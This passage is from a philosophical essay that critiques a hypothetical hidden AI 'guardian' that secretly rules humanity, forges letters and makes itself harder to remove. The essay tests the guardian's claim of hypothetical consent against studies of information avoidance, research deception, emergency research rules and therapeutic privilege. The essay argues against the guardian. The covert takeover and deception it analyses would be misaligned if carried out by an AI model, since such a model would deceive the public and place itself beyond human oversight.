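| whether the sapphire you bought abroad is genuine? | 48.6% |
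| the sex of your unborn child? | 40.3% |

The Spanish answers were similar. Only about 1% of people in either country wanted to know everything on the list. However, the researchers had picked questions that seemed likely to make people refuse, and left out ones most people would want answered, such as next week's lottery numbers. The table therefore shows that most people prefer not to know some things, but it doesn't measure a general preference for not knowing.

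Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain these choices by the regret people expect to feel. In their theory, each possible answer has a value, which is the benefit of knowing it minus the drawbacks, and staying ignorant counts as zero. People choose based on the answer whose value is furthest from zero. Suppose a 50-year-old gives −50 to learning that she will die soon and +20 to learning that she will live to a great age. Because −50 is further from zero, she would rather not ask. The theory also predicts that cautious people will refuse to know more often. People who preferred a sure gain to a gamble did refuse more often on all ten questions, though only by 4 percentage points on average.

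This theory applies only where people eventually find out what they declined to know. People eventually learn of a death or divorce, so someone who declines to hear about it in advance is choosing when to find out. The guardian's subjects would never find out, so consenting to its rule would mean choosing never to know.

The sapphire question is closest to the guardian's case because it is the only one in which somebody may have deceived the respondent. She imagines having paid a dealer in Sri Lanka €2,000 for a stone, with no chance to complain or return it. A test would cost another €50, yet 51.4% of the Germans would have paid for it. Nearly half would not, which gives some support for the guardian's secrecy, but far more people wanted to know about a possible fraud than about their own deaths.

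People are also much keener to have information they can use. In *Measuring Information Preferences*, Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019) asked people whether they wanted information that might hurt but could improve later decisions, such as an estimate of their life expectancy, how attractive others find them, or how well an investment they rejected has done. Their first study analysed answers from 380 people recruited online. In about 32% of answers, people said they "probably" or "definitely" didn't want to know, and the share ranged from 21% to 51% depending on the question. In a later study, people's answers helped predict whether they would accept real information two weeks afterwards.

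Ho and colleagues also found that the same person can avoid information about her health and seek it out about her money. Similarly, Germans who didn't want to know about one of the happier events, such as a Christmas present, were barely more likely than others to refuse to know about another, such as the result of a football match. Since these preferences barely predict each other, they provide little evidence about what people would want to know about their government.

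### The test that most people at risk have not taken

Huntington's disease is an inherited condition that gradually destroys control of movement, thought and mood, and eventually kills. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 60. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and a direct test for it has been available since 1993.

Few people at risk of Huntington's disease take the predictive test. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, used records of 9,407 tests from all 23 British centres that offered it to estimate that only 17.4% of adults at 50% risk had been tested by 2014. A more recent review by Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues (2025), *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, reports that more than 75% choose not to take the test. The absence of a treatment probably matters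 a great deal. As of August 2026, doctors could treat some of the symptoms but had no approved drug that changed the course of the disease, according to the *Draft Scope* (2026) from ICER, an American institute that assesses new therapies. *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) reports that people who decline also worry about the effect on their children and fear a bad result.

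Some people haven't taken the test for reasons other than preferring not to know. Baig and colleagues point out that some can't easily travel to a clinic or miss work, and that many may not know that a relative has the disease. This last group resembles the guardian's subjects, in that they haven't decided against knowing because nobody has told them there is anything to decide.

One man's account in the review by Hensman Moss and colleagues shows the difference between choosing not to know and being unaware that there is anything to know. He was in his mid-thirties when he found out that his grandmother, who had recently died, had probably had Huntington's. The family later confirmed her diagnosis, and he decided to put off his own test until he and his partner wanted children. Two years later they did, and the test showed that he had the gene. The couple are now using IVF to avoid passing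 it on. He chose not to know for those two years, but before he heard about his grandmother he had no choice to make because he didn't know he was at risk, and a hidden guardian keeps everyone in that earlier position.

He could also change his mind, and clinics make an effort to allow this. A survey of Slovak families, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* (2022), describes how people can leave testing at any step and come back later in life. Nobody can unlearn the result, which is a good reason to hesitate before the test. A defender of the guardian could similarly argue that people who learned about it could never go back to thinking that they ruled themselves. That supports giving people time to decide whether they want to know, but they can't use that time if they don't know about the guardian.

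### Why people avoid what they cannot change

Across medicine as a whole, a large minority of people avoid information. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and 6 national datasets, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. It estimated that 30.3% of people avoided medical information or were likely to. The share was lowest for diabetes, at 24%, and highest for Huntington's and Alzheimer's, at 40% and 41%. The Alzheimer's figure is very weak evidence, because it comes from only three studies and its margin of error runs from 2% to 81%. The Huntington's figure is far below the share of British adults at risk who haven't taken the test, probably in part because the British figure includes people who weren't avoiding the test but had never heard about it or couldn't get to it.

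Still, the pattern is plausible. People seem readier to avoid news about an incurable disease than about one they can manage with drugs and diet. If so, the number of people who would rather not know about the guardian depends on how much they could do about it. If they could set limits on it, or replace it with a protector that doesn't forge letters, knowing would be useful, as it is with diabetes, and most people would probably want to know. If they couldn't remove or influence it, knowing would be more like getting a positive Huntington's test, and more people would probably prefer not to know.

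By making itself harder to remove, the guardian could increase the number of people who would rather not know about it, and then cite their preference in support of its rule. This is a problem for its justification, because their preference may be sensible only to the extent that the guardian has made it harder for them to act on what they learn.

Offer and colleagues also found that people who distrust the medical system are more likely to avoid medical information (a correlation of −0.25 between trust and avoidance). The correlation is modest and doesn't show that distrust causes avoidance, but it counts against reading "I'd rather not know" as "I'm happy to leave it to you". Some people who would refuse to hear about a hidden ruler might do so because the idea horrified them.

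### A right that people have to use for themselves

International agreements protect choices like the one made by the man who put off his test. The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and medicine, entitles people to know any information collected about their health, but also requires others to respect a wish not to know. UNESCO's declaration on the human genome, also from 1997, calls for respecting each person's right to decide whether to hear the results of a genetic test.

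Some philosophers doubt that there can be a right not to know, at least if its purpose is to protect autonomy. Rosamond Rhodes argued in 1998 that people can't govern their own lives without the relevant facts, so those who take their autonomy seriously have a duty to learn them. John Harris and Kirsty Keywood made a similar objection in 2001. A woman who doesn't know that she carries the Huntington's gene can't take it into account when she decides whether to have children, so her ignorance seems to leave her with less control over her life.

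The bioethicist Roberto Andorno defends the right in *The Right Not to Know* (2004). He argues that deciding what to learn about oneself is an exercise of autonomy, and that people have an interest in avoiding the distress that a prediction can cause when nothing can be done about it. But he holds that the right applies only if a person explicitly chooses not to know, so nobody may presume that she would rather not. The right can also be overridden when telling her is necessary to prevent serious harm to others.

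Andorno's argument seems stronger than his critics' in ordinary cases. The man with the affected grandmother knew roughly what he might learn from the test and what he would miss by waiting, and it would be strange to say that a clinic should have overruled him for the sake of his autonomy. The critics are right that ignorance has drawbacks, but he decided for himself when they had become too great.

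Neither view justifies the guardian's secrecy. On the critics' view, the guardian has deprived people of facts they need to govern themselves. On Andorno's view, people may choose to do without those facts, but the guardian has made that choice for them. His exception for harm to others doesn't help the guardian either, because it can justify telling people things they would prefer not to hear, but not keeping things from people who might want to hear them.

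Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero include a similar requirement in their definition of deliberate ignorance. The person must be aware of the question and choose not to learn the answer. They exclude cases where someone else withholds the answer, such as a doctor who doesn't tell a patient that she has cancer. By their definition, none of the guardian's subjects is deliberately ignorant of it, no matter how many of them would choose not to know.

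The guardian might reply that it can't offer people such a choice without hinting at its secret. A doctor can ask whether someone wants to know her test result without revealing it, but asking people whether they want to know if a hidden AI rules the world would strongly hint that one does. Doctors sometimes face a milder version of this problem, since an offer to discuss a Huntington's test result would alarm a patient with no family history of the disease. This explains why the guardian can't give people the choice that Andorno requires, but it doesn't show that they have made that choice.

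### Finding out that someone arranged your life

Decisions about whether to read secret police files are closer to the guardian's case than decisions about medical tests. Since 1992, people have been able to apply to read the files that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept on them. Many who believed they had a file never applied, some because they feared learning which friends or relatives had informed on them. They preferred not to know how a hidden power had interfered in their lives, and some of them surely judged wisely. But they had known about the Stasi while it existed, and it was gone by the time they could ask for their files. Leaving a file unread is a way of living with what the Stasi did, and hardly amounts to agreeing that it should continue.

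In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they wanted while they believed everything was real. He expected most people to refuse to plug in, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. If he was right, people have a reason to object to a guardian that gives them only the feeling of control.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose reality when he told them nothing about their real lives, 13% when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. Each group had just 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is a single student.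 Even so, about half the students in those two groups were willing to stay in an illusion after being told about it.

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) describes a version of Nozick's experience machine in which you can forget that you ever left. You are away at a conference when a stranger tells you that your life is a simulation and offers you two pills. The blue one takes you to reality, which is similar but a little duller, and where most of your friends and family either don't exist or are in machines of their own. The red one sends you back with no memory of having left. Weijers says, from his own experience of presenting both cases, that far more people choose the machine in this version than in Nozick's. This version is nearly the same as the afternoon of full information that the guardian's defenders imagine, and it suggests that some people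 would vote to forget.

De Brigard and Weijers both attribute these answers to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer things as they are. Weijers illustrates it with a study of two groups of electricity customers. One group had a reliable but expensive supply, and the other had a cheaper one that failed more often. Both groups were shown the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination they already had, and only 6% wanted what the other group had. De Brigard still defends this kind of explanation, along with aversion to risk, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

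If they are right, people's answer about the guardian would depend on when someone asked them. People deciding whether to install a hidden ruler might refuse, while the same people might decide to keep one if told that it had ruled them for years and that life had gone on much as they remembered. The second question would favor the guardian, but the guardian can ask it only because it took power without asking the first. A rival AI that had seized power in the same way would benefit from the same bias.

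Another explanation would help the guardian even less. The philosopher Basil Smith suggested that De Brigard's students may have wanted to keep their relationships rather than the status quo, since leaving the machine would have meant losing everyone they knew. Weijers tested this idea and reported the results in slides from a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). He asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine, and 42% said they should. He then asked another 101 people the same question, but told them that all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again. Of this group, 68% said they should accept.

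A woman who learned about the guardian would still have her real husband and children, and she would find out which of her colleagues' letters were genuine. So if people stay in the machine mainly to keep the people they love, their answers are not evidence that they would want to forget a hidden ruler. They might be evidence of the opposite, because the guardian's forgeries interfere with real relationships.

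Weijers also told people to ignore the effects on their families and society and to say only what would be best for themselves. That is reasonable for studying well-being, but a vote on the guardian would be about society. In an earlier experiment, he found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose the machine for a stranger than for themselves. Anyone who approves of a comfortable illusion for humanity should perhaps check whether they would approve of it for themselves.

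### A vote on the Protector God

The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark 2017) invited people to choose among the twelve futures in Tegmark's book, including the Protector God, which resembles the hidden guardian. It reports the results from the first 14,866 respondents. Because people chose whether to take part, the survey could show whether the idea attracts people interested in AI, but not what humanity would agree to. With twelve options, a future could also come first with only a tenth of the votes.

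Conn's short guide to the scenarios, which accompanied the survey, describes the Protector God in one sentence. That sentence mentions happiness and people's feeling of control, but no methods, such as delaying grants or forging letters. Someone who likes the description has not yet considered what she would be agreeing to. She is also choosing among worlds from the outside, using a list that people in the Protector God's world don't get to see and that includes the Benevolent Dictator, whose rule everyone knows about.

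### The people who want to know

In each of these studies, some people wanted to know. In the review by Hensman Moss and colleagues, one of them, whose mother had Huntington's, describes the uncertainty as a dark rain cloud that was always overhead. The test came back positive, and the clinic handled it badly. But the result gave this person a reason to travel sooner and get on with other plans. They are glad they took the test, but accept that it wouldn't be right for everyone.

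A clinic can usually satisfy both people who want to know their genetic status and people who don't by telling only those who ask. This can fail because relatives share genes. If a woman tests positive for the Huntington's gene and the disease runs in her mother's family, the result shows that her mother has the gene too, even if her mother didn't want to know. The clinical primer *Huntington's disease* (2024) warns doctors about this problem, but they don't refuse to test the daughter to avoid it.

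The problem is much worse for the guardian, because it could hardly tell billions of people about itself without everyone else finding out. If 30% of people preferred not to know about the guardian, as with medical information in general, about 5.6 billion would want to be told. If people felt about it as Germans do about the date of their own death, nearly 1 billion would still want to be told or be unsure. These numbers are only illustrations, because none of the studies was about a ruler. But most adults at risk of Huntington's haven't taken the test, and no decent clinic would refuse it for that reason to someone who asked.

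## Consent to being deceived in research

Besides leaving people uninformed, the guardian sends them letters forged in their colleagues' names. Someone who would rather not know who rules her might still object to those letters. Hypothetical consent can justify the forgeries only if people can agree to be deceived, and Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that they can't.

### Why a deceived person cannot agree

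Korsgaard starts from Kant's rule that we must never treat people merely as means. On her reading, an action breaks this rule if the other person couldn't assent to it, whether or not they would mind. Suppose you ask a friend for money and falsely promise to repay it next week. She can't assent to a false promise, because she thinks you are making a real one. If she sees through you and hands over the money anyway, she is giving you a present or pretending to believe you, but she still isn't accepting a false promise. Korsgaard concludes that people can assent to something only if they know what is going on and have some power over it.

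This leaves no room for hypothetical consent. Your friend might be happy for you to keep the money, but Korsgaard thinks this makes no difference, because your friend never had a chance to choose that result. Similarly, if you steal something that its owner was planning to give you, you have still used her as a mere means. On this view, the guardian wrongs people when it forges letters to them, even if they would have approved of every word.

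Other interpretations of Kant are more favorable to the guardian. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* discusses one by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asks whether people could rationally consent to an action. He thinks the answer depends partly on the benefits and burdens of the alternatives, so people could probably consent to a forged letter that stopped a pandemic. The paper objects that Kant never argues this way. It also rejects Korsgaard's interpretation, partly because a servile person might consent to being a mere means to someone else's ends. That objection doesn't help the guardian, because it suggests that consent is sometimes not enough, not that it is unnecessary.

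Korsgaard does allow some lies. Kant held that you may not lie even to a murderer who comes to your door looking for your friend, but Korsgaard thinks you may, since the murderer is hiding his purpose and trying to use your honesty as a tool. By the same reasoning, the guardian may lie to people who are secretly building a biological weapon, but not to scientists who haven't tried to deceive anyone. She also thinks that when evil forces us to depart from our ideals, those ideals remain the goal we should work towards. A guardian that lied in an emergency would therefore have to look for ways to stop lying, which a guardian that intends to hide for ever isn't doing.

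### Agreeing to a lie without knowing which

In a footnote, Korsgaard considers the objection that someone could agree in advance to let another person lie to her. She accepts that a patient can ask her doctor not to tell her if she is fatally ill. But she asks whether a patient who agreed to be lied to, without specifying what about, would then trust the person she had made this odd agreement with. If the patient wouldn't, the lies would fail.

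Some medical researchers who study how much of a drug's effect comes from patients' expectations need participants to agree to be deceived. In a "balanced placebo" trial, they tell half of the participants that they are getting the drug and the other half that they are getting a placebo, but this is true for only some of the people in each group. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, recommend what they call authorized deception for such trials. Investigators state in the consent form that they have deliberately misdescribed certain aspects of the study and will explain them at the end, and that an independent ethics committee has checked that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately.

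Consent to being deceived in research looks like a counterexample to Korsgaard. A participant can't agree to the particular lie, but she can agree to join a study in which someone will lie to her, and she can leave if she dislikes the idea. She therefore has some of the knowledge and much of the power that Korsgaard thinks assent requires.

Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, calls authorized deception promising but thinks the consent form is too vague, and suggests that researchers say what the lie will be about. Poker players accept that an opponent will bluff about their cards, but not that the opponent will hide an extra card in a sleeve. Similarly, a form could say that researchers may deceive participants only about how well a pill works.

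The guardian's subjects haven't agreed to a specific consent form or a vague one. A specific form would warn people that they may be wrong about who governs them, which would give the secret away. A vague form might not, but the guardian hasn't offered one either.

### Whether a warning spoils the deception

Researchers can test Korsgaard's doubt by warning only some participants about deception. Holmes and Bennett did this in 1974, in an experiment that Miller and colleagues describe. They told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks after a red light came on, but never gave any. They had told one group beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception. These students did not differ from the others in reported anxiety, pulse or breathing.

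That warning said only that a few experiments involve deception. In 1986 Wiener and Erker tested a more direct one on 68 psychology students, half of whom received a consent form that said "you may be purposefully misinformed". All the students then read transcripts from a real rape trial, and the researchers told some of them the wrong verdict. The warning made no difference to how they assigned responsibility for the rape. But psychology students often expect deception anyway, so neither experiment shows much about how other people would react.

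Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tested the warning that Miller and colleagues recommend. They applied painful heat to the forearms of 40 adults, mostly students, along with an ordinary moisturizer that they called Alevocaine and described as a new anaesthetic. They secretly lowered the heat in the early trials to make the cream seem to work, then used the same heat with Alevocaine and a control cream in the final trial. On a scale from 0 to 10, people who had read the warning rated the pain 1.05 points lower with Alevocaine, compared with 1.40 points lower for people who hadn't read it. The difference between the groups could easily be chance (p = 0.57).

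Nobody in either group refused to take part or withdrew their data afterwards. Nine of the 20 people who had read the warning wondered whether Alevocaine was a real drug, but so did seven of the 20 who hadn't. The warning doesn't seem to have ruined the study. However, with only 20 people in each group, Martin and Katz could easily have missed it if the warning had halved the placebo effect.

A larger trial suggests that warning people they may be deceived can change how they behave. In *A randomized, controlled, equivalence study of authorized versus non-authorized deception*, Gogtay, Kuyare and colleagues (2020) enrolled 222 patients in Mumbai who needed a wisdom tooth removed. Everyone got the same painkiller, labelled "expensive" for some patients and "inexpensive" for others. Patients reported similar pain with and without a warning. But among those warned, 30.4% of the "inexpensive"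 group took extra medication, compared with 12.5% of the "expensive" group. Without a warning, the figures were 30% and 34.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps some of the patients who expected a trick didn't trust the cheap tablets. The result could also be a fluke, since extra medication was a secondary measure and the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.04).

These findings bear on the guardian's claim that telling people anything would defeat its purpose. Researchers have given much the same reason for not warning participants, but so far warnings seem to do less damage than they feared. The guardian can fairly reply that students in a pain study have little reason to look for the deception, whereas people building biological weapons would take even a vague warning very seriously. That reply is weaker if the guardian hides only to preserve people's feeling of control.

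Another worry about warnings is that they put people off taking part. Miller and colleagues answer that if people stay away because of a warning, they evidently don't want researchers to deceive them, which casts doubt on deceiving them without one. Similarly, if a hidden guardian expects people to reject it as soon as they hear that it would deceive them, it has evidence against its premise that they would consent.

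### Whether people want a warning

Most people in each group of Martin and Katz's study were content with the form they had received. Of the 20 who had read the warning, 19 were happy to have had it or had no strong preference. Of the 20 who hadn't, 17 didn't wish they had been warned, and ten of these thought a warning would have made them suspicious and biased their answers. The guardian might cite these 17 as evidence that people can be content without a warning. But they answered after the researchers had told them everything, and the secret was only about a moisturizer.

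Patients in Mumbai felt differently. Gogtay and colleagues report that 63% of those who weren't warned about deception thought the researchers could have told them there would be some. Among those who were warned, 84% said it was good to have known.

Patients with depression have more at stake than students with a sore arm. Dowrick, Hughes and colleagues (2007), in *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, held interviews and group discussions in Liverpool about a balanced placebo trial of antidepressants. The participants were 14 general practitioners, eight psychiatrists and five patients who had experienced depression. The overwhelming majority found it unacceptable to tell patients about the deception only after the trial. Authorized deception was the most widely accepted approach, though some participants thought that patients would guess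 the lie.

The researchers also described a trial in which doctors would tell patients they would "probably" get the drug, or "probably" get a placebo, and a third of the patients would get the other one. All five patients said they would be likely to take part. This may be because the statement is true, although it is still meant to mislead.

A sample of 27 people can't show what share of the public would agree, but their reasons are useful. One doctor said that if he lied to patients about a trial, he couldn't expect them to believe him about their own health or their children's. Another thought that people might accept a couple of weeks of deception but not two months. The doctors tended to prefer not to know about the deception, so that they could feel honest with their patients, but the patients tended to want their doctors to know, because they relied on the doctors for protection.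 The guardian's deception has no end date, and nobody its subjects trust knows about it.

### Asking other people instead

The psychologist Stanley Milgram became famous in the 1960s for telling volunteers to give another person, who was actually an actor, what they believed were painful electric shocks. Critics objected that the volunteers hadn't consented to what he really did to them. In *Subject Reaction*, Milgram (1977) proposed a remedy he called presumptive consent. Researchers would describe an experiment in full, including the deception, to a group of people and ask whether they would have agreed to take part. If enough said yes, the researchers could run it on other people who didn't know about the deception.

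Milgram's method is a direct attempt to measure hypothetical consent, and it is better than the guardian's in one respect. His researchers would ask real people, who might unexpectedly say no, whereas the guardian relies on its own predictions. The guardian could copy the method without revealing itself by commissioning a survey about an imaginary hidden ruler, but people might be more relaxed about a ruler they thought was fictional.

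Presumptive consent doesn't show whether a particular participant would agree. Even if 95% of people say they would have agreed, the researchers don't know which of their participants are in the other 5%. Um argues that respecting a participant means asking whether she is willing, rather than whether a reasonable person would be. She is entitled to refuse for a bad reason or for none. If she later complains that she would never have taken part, the researchers can't answer her by saying that most people wouldn't mind.

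Um also thinks deceiving someone can wrong them even if they would have agreed to it. People have an interest in being in touch with reality, even when the truth wouldn't change what they do. Someone who lies to you about your bank balance wrongs you even if you weren't planning to spend the money.

People's answers also depend on the kind of deception researchers ask about. In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022) asked 1,209 people who do paid online tasks whether researchers should be allowed to lie about the purpose of a study, and 78% said yes. When the researchers offered money for accurate guesses about other people's answers, the average guess was that 54% would say yes. So people may be more tolerant of deception than their peers expect, which slightly supports the claim that they would consent to a hidden guardian.

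But lying about a study's purpose is one of the mildest kinds of deception, and approving of it as a policy doesn't mean agreeing to take part. The same people were most concerned about false feedback about themselves and about being measured without their knowledge, such as by secret filming, though their concern was low overall. The guardian does both on a much larger scale. It watches everyone, and if it delays a scientist's grant, she may take the delay as a judgement on her work.

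### When American researchers may deceive people

In the United States, deceptive research usually goes before an institutional review board, a committee that protects participants. William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* and Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* explain the federal rules to researchers and add some conditions. Certain low-risk studies, such as surveys and harmless behavioural experiments, can be exempt from the usual requirements. An exempt study may involve deception only if participants agree in advance to be misled about its nature or purpose, or to be left unaware of it.

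Studies that aren't exempt can get a waiver, which is the closest precedent for the guardian in these rules because it lets researchers deceive people without their prior agreement. The review board must find that the study poses minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. It must also find that the waiver won't harm participants' rights and welfare, and that the research couldn't practicably be done without it. Researchers must normally tell participants the truth afterwards.

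| Condition | Could the guardian meet it? | Does concealment itself make it impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants agree in advance to some deception, unless the board waives this | No, because nobody has agreed to anything | Yes, if even a vague warning would reveal the guardian |
| The risk is minimal | Doubtful, since a delayed grant can end a career | No |
| Researchers don't deceive people about facts that would affect their willingness | No, because some people would refuse a hidden ruler | No |
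| No honest method would work | Perhaps when it is stopping weapon builders | No |
| An independent committee reviews the plan | No, because the guardian reviews its own plans | Yes, if no human may know about it |
| Researchers explain the deception afterwards | No | Yes, for as long as it hides |
| Participants can leave and withdraw their data | No | Yes, because people can't choose to leave something they don't know they are in |

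The condition about willingness relies partly on hypothetical consent. Oregon State University says that deception is generally unacceptable if, in the board's judgement, a participant might have declined had she known the study's true purpose. William & Mary asks researchers to exclude, before the study begins, people who might be unwilling. A prediction that someone would refuse can therefore keep her out of a study or stop it altogether. Predicted agreement isn't enough to let a study go ahead, whereas the guardian treats it as sufficient.

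The requirement that no honest method would work is stricter than it may sound, because researchers can be wrong about what they need to hide. Rahwan and colleagues ran two experiments, with 927 and 1,209 people, in which participants could earn more by lying about coin flips or die rolls. Telling participants the study's true purpose did not reliably change how honest they were. A psychologist who assumed she had to hide an interest in honesty would have deceived them unnecessarily. The guardian may also be wrong about what it has to hide, and it has no colleagues who could run an experiment and correct it.

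Outside review is especially important when the board grants a waiver, because the participants don't know about the deception, while the board does and can refuse permission. The guardian could allow similar review by telling a dozen people everything and giving them real power to stop it. It would then no longer answer only to itself. The secret might leak, but unless it did, nearly all of the world's 8 billion people would still be unaware of the guardian.

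Researchers don't always have to explain the deception to participants right away, or at all. Oregon State University allows them to delay the explanation when early participants might tell later ones. A review board can also waive it when learning the truth would harm participants more than the deception, for example if researchers chose a student for a study because of some negative trait. A hidden guardian could similarly argue that it would hurt people to learn that they don't rule themselves. But a researcher can't grant herself this exception, and she doesn't go on governing the student after the study.

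The guardian might object that these rules are too strict for it. Miller and colleagues point out that everyday deception, such as a polite lie, usually aims to benefit the person deceived, whereas researchers deceive people to benefit science. The guardian deceives people partly to keep them alive, which is a much better reason than finding out how a placebo works. But a polite lie doesn't give the liar control over the other person's life, and that person can usually find out the truth by asking someone else.

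## Emergency treatment and withheld diagnoses

Doctors sometimes act for a patient's own good without informed consent, which is closer to the guardian's case than lying to students about a moisturizer. An ambulance crew treats an unconscious man without asking him, and in the United States it may give him an experimental drug. More rarely, a doctor withholds a diagnosis from a conscious patient because hearing it would harm her health. The guardian could cite emergency treatment to defend acting without asking, and withheld diagnoses to defend keeping quiet afterwards.

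### Experiments on people who cannot answer

Enoch's unconscious patients needed an ordinary transfusion. Emergency research is harder to justify, because nobody yet knows whether the new treatment works, and some patients will get a different one for comparison. The FDA, which licenses medicines in the United States, created what it called a "narrow exception" for this research in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). The current rule is *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A review board may approve a study only if a doctor who isn't otherwise involved agrees and the study meets the rule's other conditions.

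1. The patients' lives are in danger, the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and researchers need evidence about what works.
2. Consent isn't feasible. The patients are too ill to give it, treatment has to start before anyone could get consent from a legal representative, and researchers can't reasonably tell in advance who the patients will be.
3. Taking part could directly benefit the patients. Animal studies and other early evidence have to support this, and the risks have to be reasonable.
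4. Researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the exception.
5. Researchers work out how long they have before treatment would come too late. Within that time they try to reach a representative and ask for consent. If they can't find one, they try to ask a relative whether he or she objects.
6. They have an approved consent form ready for anyone they are able to ask.
7. They consult representatives of the communities that the patients will come from, and announce the plan, its risks and its expected benefits there before the study begins. Afterwards they publish the results.
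8. An independent committee monitors the data.
9. As soon as feasible, someone tells the patient that he is in the study and may leave without penalty. If he is still incapacitated, a representative or relative hears this instead, and if he dies first, his family does.

As of August 2026, the eCFR listed no amendment to this rule since 1996. Counsel Stack's *Protection of Human Subjects*, a copy of the surrounding regulations, lists a separate exception for studies of minimal risk, but secretly ruling the world would carry more than minimal risk.

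The guardian fits some of the emergency conditions well. An engineered pandemic threatens people's lives, and stopping one benefits them directly. But the guardian fits the consent condition poorly, because the rule doesn't excuse researchers from seeking consent just because asking is awkward. The guardian's subjects are everyone, so it knows in advance whom to ask, and they are well enough to answer.

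The public announcement is a more surprising obstacle. Researchers can't ask a man who is bleeding to death by the road, but they can tell his town months earlier that ambulance crews may try a new treatment on people in that state. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* describes a trial of plasma in air ambulances between 2014 and 2017 in which residents who objected could request an opt-out bracelet. The rule requires consultation but doesn't oblige researchers to drop a study that residents dislike. Still, being unable to ask a particular patient is no excuse for telling nobody. The guardian could likewise have announced that an AI may interfere to stop pandemics, without revealing when or how.

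### Twelve hours without blood

A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin, led to a public dispute over the limits of the emergency rule. Its makers hoped it would keep badly bleeding patients alive until they could get blood. *Human Polymerized Hemoglobin for the Treatment of Hemorrhagic Shock* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2009) reports that the trial enrolled 714 injured patients at 29 urban trauma centres in the United States. Ambulance crews gave some of them PolyHeme and others a salt solution, the usual treatment.

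Few people objected to that comparison. Critics objected to what happened in hospital, where the patients who had started on salt solution could have blood at once. The others stayed on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours after their injury, receiving at most six units. Several bioethicists told American Medical News (2004) that the main reason for the waiver, the lack of a satisfactory treatment, no longer applied once a patient reached a hospital with blood. Kipnis, King and Nelson (2006) took the dispute to the review boards in *An Open Letter to IRBs Considering Northfield Laboratories' PolyHeme Trial*. Senator Charles Grassley then wrote, in a letter from the Senate Finance Committee, that officials at the federal office for protecting research subjects considered the trial unethical, although the FDA had approved it.

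According to a later review, *Hemoglobin-based oxygen carrier*, the 12-hour period was meant to imitate a battlefield or a remote area without available blood. But the patients were in cities, and their median journey to hospital took 26 minutes. Steven Gould, the chief executive of the company that made PolyHeme, called research without prior consent a "conundrum", according to Bioethics Today's *Northfield Goes on Record on Polyheme Issues*.

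Deaths after 30 days did not differ significantly. Patients on PolyHeme had more adverse events, but Moore and colleagues concluded that its benefits outweigh its risks when a patient needs blood and none is available. Regulators never approved the product.

I think the critics were right about the hospital stage. The rule requires that the treatments available to these patients be unsatisfactory, and the hospital had blood, though the trial may have been the quickest way to learn how people fare without it. Researchers also had much longer to find a relative during those twelve hours than during the ambulance ride.

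The guardian's excuse for acting without consent expires in the same way. While someone is about to release a virus, there may be no time to consult anybody. A month later the danger has passed, and people could get protection from other sources, such as a public health agency that has seen the guardian's evidence. If the guardian still acts without consent, it resembles a researcher who keeps a patient on PolyHeme when the hospital has plenty of blood. The trial's critics didn't have to be patients or know any, but they could object only because they knew about the trial. Nobody can object when a hidden guardian continues past the emergency, because nobody knows it exists.

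### Truths that would make a patient ill

Under the doctrine of therapeutic privilege, a doctor may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. Similar reasoning appears in an ancient Hippocratic text, which advises doctors to reveal nothing about a patient's condition because many patients have got worse after hearing the truth.

*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a decision by the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, set the modern limits of the doctrine. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. His surgeon, Dr Spence, recommended a spinal operation without mentioning that it carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked if the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed. Within hours he was paralysed from the waist down, and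 years later he still walked on crutches.

Spence testified that mentioning the risk would have been bad medicine because it might frighten patients away from surgery they needed, or upset them so badly that the surgery failed. The judges accepted that a doctor may sometimes stay silent if the news would make a patient too distraught to decide rationally or would damage her health, but not just because she might refuse the treatment. A doctor who invoked this privilege would have to prove that it applied, and might still have to tell a close relative. Nothing suggested that Canterbury was unusually fragile, so the court ordered a new trial.

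The judges feared that a wider privilege "might devour the disclosure rule itself". Under their rule, doctors have to mention a risk if a reasonable patient would probably give it weight in deciding whether to go ahead. The risks that matter most are the ones most likely to make her refuse. If doctors could stay silent whenever they expected a refusal, they would have to disclose only the risks that wouldn't change a patient's mind. The judges also thought that a doctor who reasons this way treats normal people as unstable or perverse for disagreeing with him.

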